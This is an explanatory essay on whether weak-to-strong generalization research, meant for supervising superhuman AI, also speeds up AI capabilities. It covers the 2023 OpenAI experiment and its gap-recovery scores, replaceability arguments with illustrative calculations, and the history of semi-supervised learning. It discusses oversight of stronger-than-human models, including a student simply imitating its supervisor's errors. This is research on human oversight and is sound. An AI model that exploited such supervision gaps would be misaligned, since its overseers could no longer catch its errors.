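# Would label-efficient learning advance as fast without safety researchers? The capability side effects of weak-to-strong research

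## What is weak-to-strong research, and why might it speed up AI capabilities?

Weak-to-strong research is the study of how to train a stronger AI model using only labels or feedback from a weaker supervisor. Its name and standard experiment come from a paper that a safety team at OpenAI released in December 2023. The team wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method that worked would also let any developer train a good model on cheap, mediocre labels, so this safety work may speed up AI in general. A common reply is that the speed-up is small, because other machine learning researchers already study how to learn from few or poor labels and would find the same methods anyway.

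### Labels, and how to manage without good ones

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as the word "spam" attached to an email. In supervised learning, a model trains on many labeled examples until it can label new ones. Labels cost money because people usually write them, and they cost more when the task requires expertise, such as finding a subtle error in a proof. Label-efficient learning is any method that trains a model to perform well with few, cheap or unreliable labels.

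Semi-supervised learning, one branch of label-efficient learning, trains a model on a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one, such as 500 bird photographs labelled by species and 50,000 unlabelled ones. Weakly supervised learning, another branch, uses labels that the developer knows to be noisy, coarse or machine-made. For example, a shop might label every review containing the word "refund" as a complaint and accept that some labels will be wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives coarse logical rules and the output of a language model as typical sources of such labels. Both branches use pseudo-labels, which a model produces and a developer then uses as training targets. If one model guesses "heron" for an unlabelled photograph, a second model can train on that guess as if an expert had supplied it.

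A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, an initial stage in which it learns to predict text without labels. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning. For instance, a developer may train the raw model on several thousand questions with well-written answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text with more questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used form of post-training, human raters compare two replies and pick the better one. These choices are also labels, and they are expensive. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and the language model then trains to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

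### The 2023 experiment

RLHF works as long as raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when raters no longer can, for example when someone has to judge whether a million lines of complicated code written by a model are safe to run. Ansh points out in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* that supervised learning in general also relies heavily on a labeller who is more capable than the model.

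Superhuman models of this kind did not exist in 2023, so the team built a stand-in from models that did. A small model played the part of the human and a large one played the part of the superhuman system. For each task the experiment had three training steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a batch of fresh examples, and its mistakes stay in.
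2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on true labels instead, to learn how well it could have done. Its score is the ceiling.

The tasks came from chess puzzles, the reward-modelling data behind ChatGPT, and 22 standard language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

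The team scored each student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as true ones. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the gap was. Scores of 60%, 61.5% and 62% also give 0.75, even though training on true labels would have improved on the supervisor by only 2 points.

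The student trains to copy its supervisor, and with unlimited data and time it would copy the errors too, so the PGR might never rise above 0. The team hoped it would because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge. On this view, the weak labels only have to identify the task, and the skill comes from the student. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has rather than teaching it something new.

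Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, though by very different margins. On the language tasks, when a model at the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 system) supervised GPT-4, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half the gap. The best method, which added a training term that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident answers, recovered nearly 80%. The baseline for that improvement is uncertain, because Burns and colleagues also report a median of only about 25% under plain fine-tuning for the very smallest supervisor and the largest student. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk on the paper, Burns and Izmailov (2024) gave accuracies of about 62% for a GPT-2-level supervisor and about 90% for GPT-4 trained on true labels. Recovering half of that gap would put the student at 76%, and recovering four fifths at about 84%.

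In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were near in size. Using a chain of intermediate-sized models, each labelling data for the next, helped a good deal. Results were worst in reward modelling, where plain fine-tuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. The method that did so well on the language tasks did not help there. This matters for the worry about capabilities because reward modelling was the only setting of the three taken directly from the post-training of a commercial product. The team described its methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

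These figures are now out of date. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the set-up "a workhorse" for research on imperfect supervision, and newer methods aim to improve the scores. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap in the early work between weakly supervised students and models trained on true labels, and proposes to close most of it by having the student learn which weak labels to trust. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on their own, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain then vanished in production, so a high PGR on a small test pair is weak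 evidence of how well a method would work in training commercial models.

### One method, two uses

Burns and colleagues intended the research for safety. If a weak supervisor can draw out what a much stronger model knows, people could train a reward model to recognise bad behaviour too subtle for them to spot, or a classifier to catch unsafe code that no expert can follow. Above all, they hoped to align the first model able to automate alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend). That model could then help align still stronger systems.

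However, none of the three steps is specific to safety. The language datasets covered sentiment and school science as well as ethics, and one advantage the team listed is that researchers can apply the set-up to any task of interest. A blog post from the same team, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, describes the goal as drawing out the strong model's capabilities "as if we could train it on ground truth supervision", which is also what a developer of a medical, legal or coding model wants. Suppose a company needs 100,000 expert labels at $10 each, or $1 million in total. At a PGR close to 1, it could spend a small part of that on training a weak supervisor, let the supervisor label the remaining examples, and end up with nearly the same product.

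Weak-to-strong methods may add more to capabilities by making new tasks trainable than by saving money. Some tasks have no good labels because no person can reliably judge the answers. A method that works on them makes a model useful at something it could not previously be trained to do, and most people would call that a gain in capability. The same blog post also mentions a more modest use of weak-to-strong training, as a "sample complexity technique" that reduces the number of human judgements needed.

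The team did not hide any of this. Its list of advantages includes the point that success "will be practically useful even before we develop superhuman models", since it would be more convenient to align GPT-4 with only weak human supervision or with supervision from a GPT-3-level model. An appendix goes further and treats usefulness today as a test of the research: if the findings never helped with current models, that would be a sign of being on the wrong track. The milestone it proposes is to train GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision, which would make alignment "much simpler and cheaper today". But following instructions is also what turns a raw language model into something people will pay for. For present-day systems, cheaper alignment and cheaper product development are to a large extent the same thing. (The appendix does warn against putting usefulness today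 ahead of resemblance to the future problem.)

Two considerations limit how large the effect on capabilities could be. First, better weak-to-strong methods bring a student closer to what it could do if trained on true labels, but they don't raise that ceiling. Second, labels may not be what holds developers back. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* presents as the default view that a developer can eventually pay people for more feedback, and that a few thousand samples seem to be about enough in practice. If so, cheaper labels would save some money and change little else. That is more plausible for training a model to converse politely than for training it to do research mathematics, where few people can write the labels.

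A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, including the rater's errors. Burns and colleagues simulated this by adding the weak supervisor's label to every prompt, so the strong model could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with their best method. The safety use therefore depends on solving this imitation problem, which the standard experiment mostly leaves out. A company that trains a large model on a small model's labels today already matches the standard experiment's setup, so it can benefit without solving the problem.

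### The replaceability defence

When safety research speeds up general AI capabilities, the speed-up is called a capability externality. Its size depends on how useful the method is and also on lead time, which is how much earlier the method becomes available because a given group worked on it. If another group would have published the same method a month later, the lead time is one month, however valuable the method turns out to be. Replaceability is the extent to which others would have produced the same result if a given researcher had not.

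The defence of weak-to-strong research rests on these two ideas:

1. Weak-to-strong research speeds up AI capabilities through its contribution to label-efficient learning.
2. Mainstream machine learning already invests heavily in label-efficient learning, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
3. Without the safety researchers, that investment would have produced the same methods, or equally good ones, at nearly the same time.

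Therefore the capability externality of weak-to-strong research is small: at most a short lead time on methods that were coming anyway.

This argument is compatible with the methods being valuable to companies. The more valuable they are, the more reason others have to look for them. The paper itself gives the second premise some initial support, since it classes weak-to-strong learning as a special type of weakly supervised learning and says many semi-supervised methods should carry over. The safety side of the field is also small, equivalent to 2 to 20 full-time researchers according to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025). But neither this small headcount nor heavy spending elsewhere settles the third premise, since a large field can leave a particular question unasked for years. The argument depends most on this premise, which is also the hardest to check because it concerns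 what would have happened without safety researchers.

There are four objections to the argument. First, safety teams inside large laboratories can experiment on models that most outside researchers cannot access, so outsiders might have found the same methods much later or not at all. Second, earlier researchers mostly did not study what happens when the student is far more capable than its teacher, and raising this question may itself have been the contribution nobody else was about to make. Third, OpenAI released *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) with free code and a $10 million grants programme for alignment research, and this publicity may have drawn in people whose later work advanced capabilities. Fourth, a method invented at a company that trains frontier models (the most capable models of the day) may enter their training sooner than an outsider's equivalent would, and even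 a short lead time could matter for those models.

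## How is a replaceable contribution measured?

A capability externality can conveniently be measured in days of AI progress. If safety research has a side effect of one day, AI systems reach each level of ability one day sooner than they would have without it. Two simple calculations estimate this number. The share model starts from the size of the safety group relative to the rest of its field, and the lead-time model starts from how much sooner a single method became available. Their answers can easily differ by a factor of fifty. All inputs in the worked examples are illustrative.

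### The share model

Economists often describe research as a kind of production, in which researchers go in and progress comes out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a standard version from the economist Charles Jones:

new progress = (researchers)^λ × (progress so far)^(1 − β)

The exponent β measures how quickly further percentage gains become harder to find as the field advances. The exponent λ is an elasticity, the percentage by which progress rises when the number of researchers working at the same time rises by 1% and other inputs stay fixed. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but if λ = 0.5, it raises progress by only about 41%, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

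Suppose a safety group adds an extra share s to the researchers already in a field. Progress then rises by a factor of (1 + s)^λ, and for small s the increase is close to λ·s. An example takes four steps:

1. Twenty safety researchers work beside 2,000 others on label-efficient learning, so s is 1%.
2. With λ = 0.5, the subfield advances 0.5% faster.
3. The subfield supplies 10% of all AI progress, so AI as a whole advances 0.05% faster.
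4. Over a year, 0.05% of 365 days is about 0.2 days, or a little over four hours.

Economists disagree about λ. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates and found an average of around 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias and higher values in studies that measured research input by labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, following earlier work on the wider economy. In the example, a λ of 0.2 gives a side effect of under two hours a year, and 0.75 gives about six and a half hours.

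*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI-specific estimates come from a period when computing power grew rapidly, which makes it hard to separate its effect from that of better ideas. Another problem is that one of these estimates uses the number of distinct authors on published papers as a stand-in for research labour. Still, raising λ from 0.2 to 1 changes the answer only fivefold.

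Headcount is also a rough measure of research input. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI systems that do research and computing power for experiments into one quantity, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. On that weighting, 1% more researchers with no extra computing power would raise research input by only about a third of 1%, and the side effect in the example would fall to 0.06 days. A safety team with an unusually large computing budget would add more to research input than another team of the same size. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation properly, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI models for research.

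### The lead-time model

The second calculation looks at one method:

side effect = the method's share of overall progress × lead time

If a safety team publishes a method that accounts for 5% of AI progress, and other researchers would have found it six months later, the team has sped up AI progress by about nine days (5% of six months).

The 5% can mean two things. A method might speed up progress for as long as developers use it, for example by making every later experiment cheaper. AI then advances 5% faster during the six months before other researchers would have developed the method themselves. After that, AI advances at the same pace as it would have without the safety team's work, but it stays nine days ahead.

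The method might instead be a one-off improvement, equal to 5% of a year's progress. AI is then about 18 days ahead for six months, until others would have found the method anyway. The lead also averages nine days over the year, but none of it lasts unless developers used the head start to discover something else. The one-off reading often seems more natural for a method that lets a company replace expensive labels with cheap ones.

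Even a lasting head start may shrink. If β is above zero, a field slightly ahead of schedule faces slightly harder problems with the same number of researchers, so it loses some of its lead. In the share model, this limits the total lead. If the subfield doubles in size every year and the safety group always adds 1% to it, the group can put it at most about five days ahead, however many years the work continues, because the subfield would have grown by that 1% in about five days anyway. For AI as a whole, the limit is half a day.

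AI might escape this limit if it speeds up its own development enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on a common index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though they see signs that it is rising.

### Why the two answers differ

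Nine days is about fifty times the share model's figure, yet the two results are compatible. Divide the 2,000 mainstream researchers into 100 groups of 20. Suppose that the subfield's whole contribution for the year, 10% of AI progress, comes from two methods worth 5% each, and that every group is equally likely to find one. Each group then has about a 2% chance, and 2% of nine days is about 0.2 days. (The match is this close because a λ of 0.5 happens to play the same part in the sum as a lead time of half a year.)

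The share model therefore gives an average over groups whose results nobody knows yet, while the nine days apply to a group that has already found one of the two methods. A funder considering a new team should use something like the average, but someone judging work from 2023 can look at the methods themselves instead of assuming they are average.

How much this matters depends on how unequal research contributions are. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested changes that developers had made to language model training and measured how much computing power each one saved. Most of the changes they tested individually improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, counting every doubling of efficiency equally. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design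 behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and amount of training data.

These results are extrapolated from small experiments and concern pretraining, whereas weak-to-strong methods belong mostly to post-training. If contributions to post-training are similarly unequal, most groups have almost no effect and a few have a very large one, so hardly any group is near the average.

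The lead-time model is easy to misuse for the same reason. People remember the methods that worked. If a group advances the field by nine days in one year and not at all in the next nine, its side effect averages 0.9 days a year. A calculation that starts from the group's best-known paper will leave out the other nine years.

### Duplicated work

One reason for a low λ is that people who work at the same time often do the same thing, which economists call "stepping on toes". A low λ helps the replaceability defence. If a safety group does 1% of the work in its field and λ = 0.5, the field would slow by only about 0.5% without it. Dividing the field's total progress by the number of researchers would credit the group with the full 1%. Chappell (2021) discusses this way of assigning credit in *Parfit's Ethics* as the "share-of-the-total" view. It overstates what the group changed whenever extra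 researchers add less than the average one.

However, λ describes additions to a field where people work on overlapping problems, and a group with an unusual question may duplicate very little. Suppose only five other people study how to train strong students from weak supervisors, and they would supply 0.5% of AI progress on their own. Adding 20 researchers makes the workforce five times as large. With λ = 0.5, progress on the topic rises by a factor of about 2.24 (the shortcut λ·s fails for an increase this big), and the side effect is about 2.3 days a year. This is more than ten times the earlier figure for the same 20 people, and the difference comes only from where the field's boundary is drawn and how much weight the topic is given.

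A defender can answer that the count should include everyone whose methods would do the same job, whatever they call the problem. That seems right to me in principle, but whether the count is five colleagues or 2,000 then depends on how much the methods overlap. Headcount may also be a poor guide to replaceability at the top of a field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not substitute for one genius.

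### What the researchers would otherwise have done

Both models compare the world as it is with one in which the safety researchers contribute nothing to AI. But some of them would otherwise have taken jobs improving AI capabilities. Suppose 10 of the 20 would have worked on label-efficient learning at a company. If the company hires no one in their place, safety research has added only 10 people to the subfield, and the share model's figure halves to about 0.1 days a year. If all 20 would have done the same work elsewhere, the figure is zero.

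But companies usually refill posts. If this company fills eight of the ten with people from outside AI, the net addition is 18 researchers and the side effect barely changes. The replaceability argument applies to the capability jobs that safety researchers turn down as well as to the methods they publish, so a defender who applies it only to the methods must give a reason.

The replaceability argument has a longer history in the ethics of career choice. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) is an academic source for it. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls the comparison between a person and one replacement the "Simple Analysis" and criticises it because the replacement leaves another job, which someone else fills, and so on. A full account has to add up the effects at every step.

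The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once used replaceability as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it wrote that people had overstated the importance of replaceability. It concluded that one needs a much more detailed analysis to be confident that someone's impact is low because others would replace them. The same caution applies to a claim that a research method was "coming anyway".

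### Many small contributions

Each research group could dismiss a side effect of 0.2 days, but together these effects might be large. More generally, Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, traces this view mainly to cases in which several acts overdetermine a harm, so that it would have happened without any one of them.

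Small contributions and overdetermined ones need different treatment. In one of Parfit's examples of small contributions, many people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives each man only a drop, but together the drops relieve his thirst. The share model handles such cases as long as nobody rounds a small number down to zero. If 50 safety groups of 20 join the 2,000 mainstream researchers, AI gains about eight days a year. The first group to join adds 0.18 days and the last about 0.15, and the 50 groups' additions sum to the total.

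Measuring each team's contribution separately fails when the contribution is overdetermined. Suppose two safety teams would publish the same method in the same month, and that without either of them it would have appeared six months later. Each team's lead time is zero, because the other would have published the method anyway. Yet together they brought the method forward by six months, and the side effect is nine days.

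Parfit later changed his mind about what follows from such cases. In a draft paper, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that it is enough to consider the effects of single acts. If the water cart is already full, an extra pint only makes it overflow, so nobody has a reason to add one. He still allowed that people who each do the best they can, given what the others do, may together do worse than they could have.

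His practical advice was to act on expected effects. If holding back has no downside and there is even a slight chance that the other team would hold back too, each team should hold back. The case is different if holding back has a downside, because a team that holds back alone then makes things slightly worse. Stopping weak-to-strong research has such a downside, since the team also gives up whatever the work would have done for safety.

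Whichever of Parfit's views is correct, the replaceability defence requires comparing the actual world with one without any safety researchers. Two safety teams therefore cannot each name the other as the replacement. The only replacements that count are people who would have done the work without any interest in safety.

### What the evidence has to supply

A fuller version of the lead-time formula separates the things that need evidence:

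side effect = gain if everyone used the method × real use × part that other methods do not supply × lead time

With a lead time of six months, the earlier method worth 5% has a side effect of nine days. That falls to 1.8 days if developers use the method in only half of the relevant training and existing methods already supply 60% of its benefit.

Methods can overlap heavily even when each works well alone. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested and predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement. A weak-to-strong method's score against plain fine-tuning may therefore be a poor measure of what it adds to a training process that already includes other ways of coping with bad labels.

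Relative field size is a direct input to the share model and also gives a first guess at lead time. Suppose each group of 20 working on a question has a 1% chance per year of finding the method. A hundred such groups would take about a year on average to find it, and five would take about twenty. A big field shortens the lead time only if enough of its members are working on the question, or on another with the same answer. Publication dates of similar methods are better evidence of lead time than headcounts, though papers published after the safety team's may have been influenced by it.

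Whether developers use a method is the quantity most likely to make the others irrelevant. If no developer trains a model with the method, and it doesn't lead to another method that developers use, its side effect on capabilities is zero, however early it appeared.

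## How much does mainstream machine learning invest in learning from few or poor labels?

The replaceability defence assumes that mainstream machine learning already invests heavily in label-efficient learning for reasons unrelated to safety. The field's history supports this. Research on semi-supervised learning goes back to the 1960s, according to *DoubleMatch* (2022), and the best-known methods came from universities and companies that wanted to save on labels. The size of the investment is much harder to establish, because the available counts measure different things and mostly miss the work companies now do in post-training.

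### The main methods from 1998 to 2020

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted a program to recognise the home pages of university courses. A web page offers two kinds of evidence, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. Co-training trains a simple classifier on each. In every round, each classifier labels the few unlabelled pages it is most confident about, and both then train on the enlarged set. With 12 labelled pages and several hundred unlabelled ones, the error rate fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. (Always answering "not a course page" would have given 22%.)

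Blum and Mitchell also proved that a predictor only slightly better than chance can be enough to start from. Its guesses from one kind of evidence serve as noisy labels for training a predictor on the other kind, which can become arbitrarily accurate without any more true labels. The proof assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent given the correct label, which they conceded is not very plausible.

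In 2004 the idea took a more general form. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is: a model that gives "heron" and "stork" 50% each has high entropy, and one that gives them 99% and 1% has low entropy. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, trained classifiers to maximise

fit to the labelled examples − λ × entropy on the unlabelled examples

where λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count. This pushes the boundary between two classes into regions where few examples lie, which helps if the classes really are well separated. Self-training, in which a model trains on its own confident guesses, is the special case where λ = 1. The gains were modest. On artificial data the average error fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, while true labels for every example would have brought it down to 10.4%, so the method recovered a little under a fifth of the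 gap. Burns and colleagues cite this work as similar to the confidence term in their best method for language tasks.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought a simple form of self-training to deep neural networks. At every update, the network's most probable class for an unlabelled image becomes that image's pseudo-label. The pseudo-labels start with zero weight and gain it gradually, because early guesses are poor. The method cut the error from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 labelled handwritten digits, and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000. Lee describes it as equivalent in effect to minimising entropy.

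A model that learns from its own guesses can also become more and more certain of its mistakes. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, reduced this problem by using a running average of the student as its teacher:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × current student

Tarvainen and Valpola trained a student network to match the predictions of a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's own, with random noise applied to both. The average is usually more accurate than the latest version of the student. On photographs of house numbers with 250 labels, this method cut the error to 4.4%, from 27.8% when the same network learned from the labels alone. It also reduced the best known error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a tenth of the labels, from 35.2% to 9.1%. But the ImageNet test used a much deeper network, so the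 averaging accounts for only part of that improvement.

*Data Programming* (2016) presents data programming as a general framework for weak supervision, in which experts write short rules instead of labelling examples one by one. For instance, a rule for finding sentences about drug side effects might mark a sentence "yes" if "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease. Each rule covers only some sentences, and the rules often contradict each other.

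*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presents software that estimates the accuracy of each labelling rule from its agreements and disagreements with the others, without seeing true labels. The software combines the rules' outputs into label probabilities for each example, and a neural network trains on those probabilities. On average, the resulting models performed within 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. Developers still needed a small labelled set to write and test the rules. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than by hand labelling, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than those from seven hours of hand labelling.

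Two methods from Google Research mark the high point of this line of work. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined pseudo-labels with distorted images:

1. The model classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, such as one flipped left to right.
2. If the model gives one class a probability of at least 95%, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image drops out of this update.
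3. The model trains to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40, which is four labels per class. Sohn and colleagues also reran earlier methods in the same code with the same network, so their error rates show how fast the field moved:

| Method | Error with 250 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
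|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling (2013) | 49.8% | 16.1% |
| Mean Teacher (2017) | 32.3% | 9.2% |
| MixMatch (2019) | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| ReMixMatch (2019) | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| FixMatch (2020) | 5.1% | 4.3% |

With 250 labels, FixMatch beat the next-best method, ReMixMatch, by less than half a percentage point, so without it the field would have lost little on that test. With 40 labels the difference was larger, with error rates of 11.4% and 19.1%. But much the same Google team wrote FixMatch, ReMixMatch and the earlier MixMatch, so the near-tie doesn't show that anyone else would have kept up, and a large field can still depend on a few groups for its best results.

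The other Google method needed far more labels and computing power. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained a teacher on all of ImageNet's labels and had it label 300 million more photographs. They filtered these by the teacher's confidence, then trained a larger student on both sets, distorting the images and switching off random parts of the student's network to make the task harder. The student then became the next teacher, and they ran the cycle three times.

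The final accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier model in the same family. Xie and colleagues attribute 2.9 points of that gain to the method and 0.5 to the larger network. The previous record of 86.4% had required 3.5 billion Instagram images with user tags as labels. Training the largest model took six days on 2,048 processor cores, so by 2019 at least one company was already devoting substantial computing power to this research.

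Researchers developed these methods for ordinary practical reasons. Blum and Mitchell wrote that labelled web pages are expensive because people have to label them, and their funders included DARPA, the US military's research agency. Ratner and colleagues called training data "increasingly the largest bottleneck" in putting machine learning to use, and worked with the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the Food and Drug Administration. Sohn and colleagues gave the example of medical images that only a doctor can label. None of this work depended on concern about superhuman AI, so the premise's claim about motives is well supported for this period.

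The field's choice of tasks gives the defence less support. All of the results above come from sorting examples into a fixed set of classes. That resembles the yes-or-no questions in Burns and colleagues' language tasks, but much of commercial post-training aims at long, open-ended answers, and a method that sorts photographs well may not work for those.

### Counting papers

The largest available figure is 12,118, the lifetime total of publications on the topic according to *Semi-supervised learning*, a page on the literature search site SciSpace. It is a poor measure because the count evidently includes work outside the topic, such as the paper that introduced support-vector networks, a general method for learning from fully labelled examples. The total also doesn't show when the papers were published. Spread evenly over sixty years, it would be about 200 papers a year, which is hard to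 reconcile with the output of a single application in one recent year.

That application is medical imaging. *Deep Learning Approaches for Medical Imaging Under Varying Degrees of Label Availability* (2025), a survey, shows the yearly number of semi-supervised papers growing steadily and then jumping to nearly 150 in 2021. This figure is more useful because it covers one field and one year. But much of this work concerns segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour in a scan. The survey records 88 cases of segmentation across the 126 semi-supervised papers it reviews. I doubt that many of those papers would help anyone train a language model.

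The same survey reports a slight decline in work on inexact labels, such as a single diagnosis for a whole scan when the model has to find the diseased area. The survey suggests that researchers have had few breakthroughs beyond established techniques such as pseudo-labelling.

Bibliographies give a rough minimum for the number of papers on weak-to-strong generalization. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites at least 16, on topics from vision models and reasoning to the mathematics of when a student can beat its teacher. Adding that paper itself, Burns and colleagues' original paper, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) and one further paper on the method's limits brings the count to 20 over roughly two and a half years, or about eight a year. Medical imaging alone produces nearly 150 papers a year on learning from few or poor labels,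 about 19 times as many.

That ratio is unreliable. A bibliography lists only the papers needed for its argument, so the true number of weak-to-strong papers is surely higher, perhaps several times higher. The count for label-efficient learning is also too low, because medical imaging is only a small part of the field. These two errors shift the ratio in opposite directions, and the counts don't show which is larger. The counts also cover different years.

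Papers are also hard to sort by name. One of the 16 papers is a "high-dimensional analysis of knowledge distillation" with "weak-to-strong generalization" in its subtitle, so it would belong on both sides of any comparison. (Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, usually to get a smaller model.) Since 2023, researchers with a new way of handling bad labels have also had the option of presenting it as weak-to-strong research, so part of the growth under that name may be an older kind of work renamed. Neither of the larger counts separates out learning from noisy labels, which Burns and colleagues describe as a rich literature of its own.

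A better comparison would search one database for each phrase in titles and abstracts, year by year, and then check by hand how many papers fall into both groups. Even that would count FixMatch and a minor variation on it as equal contributions. Citation counts partly correct for this. The Association for Computing Machinery lists 3,333 citations to Blum and Mitchell's co-training paper, which it published, so the idea clearly spread. But many citations are a single line in a background section, and a paper from 1998 has had 25 more years to collect them than one from 2023.

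### Counting people

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives an estimate of 2 to 20 full-time researchers without a method. The entry names three researchers and lists four papers, which have 21 different authors in total. This is compatible with the estimate because most authors divide their time among several projects, but the figure depends heavily on what fraction of each person's year one counts. Only two of the four papers have "weak-to-strong" in their titles.

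The estimate probably also misses people who would not describe themselves as safety researchers. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, for example, had support from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and Singapore's Ministry of Education, which fund science of all kinds. The review's four papers include only one of the 16 in the bibliography above, though some of the other 15 came out before 2025.

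Not everyone who studies weak-to-strong generalization is a safety researcher. A defender of this research can point out that ordinary academics also find the question worth their time. But they took it up after OpenAI published its paper, so their interest is weak evidence that they would have asked the question themselves.

If each 2021 paper on semi-supervised learning in medical imaging took one researcher-year, which is a guess, about 150 people worked on the topic full-time that year. That is 7.5 to 75 times the estimate for weak-to-strong research. The range is too wide to be much use in the share model. Twenty safety researchers beside 150 others would add 13% to the workforce, while two beside 2,000 (the illustrative figure used earlier) would add 0.1%. The estimated side effect varies more than a hundredfold, even before accounting for uncertainty about how useful the methods are.

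Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of research effort. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, copies of Claude did most of the work, which would not appear in an estimate of full-time staff or a list of authors. Companies can use AI in the same way for research unrelated to safety.

### What companies do about labels now

Present-day investment in semi-supervised learning may be found in language model pretraining rather than in image classification. Lee noted in 2013 that deep networks usually learned first from unlabelled data and then from labelled data, and that adding extra unlabelled data to the first stage made the whole process semi-supervised. A language model trained on a large part of the internet and then fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled examples fits this description.

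Medical imaging research has also shifted much of its effort from getting more out of a few labels to building models that need few labels. Learning without labels was the most prominent category in the medical imaging survey from 2018 to 2024, mainly because of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data. The number of such papers has risen sharply since 2022, and the survey predicts that large pretrained models will keep it rising.

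If pretraining counts as label-efficient learning, mainstream machine learning obviously invests heavily in it, but that investment then provides much less support for the defence. Pretraining supplies the strong student but doesn't show how a weak supervisor should train it, and investment in pretraining could grow enormously without answering that question.

Work on post-training is a closer comparison. Companies have several ways of dealing with a shortage of good labels at that stage:

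- AI feedback, in which a model compares two replies in place of a human rater. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, works this way, although Burns and colleagues point out that it still starts with a round of ordinary RLHF.
- Model graders, which score an answer against written criteria.
- Synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model has written.
- Labels bought from experts such as doctors, lawyers and programmers.

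A company that relies on these methods has a strong reason to care about training on imperfect supervision, but the amount spent on this is hard to estimate. The computing figures that Cunningham and colleagues looked for are missing, and a spending comparison would need much finer detail. Broad market figures are too coarse. Ratner and colleagues cited an estimate that $12.5 billion was spent on machine learning systems in 2017, but that estimate does not separate out spending on labels, let alone on learning to do without them.

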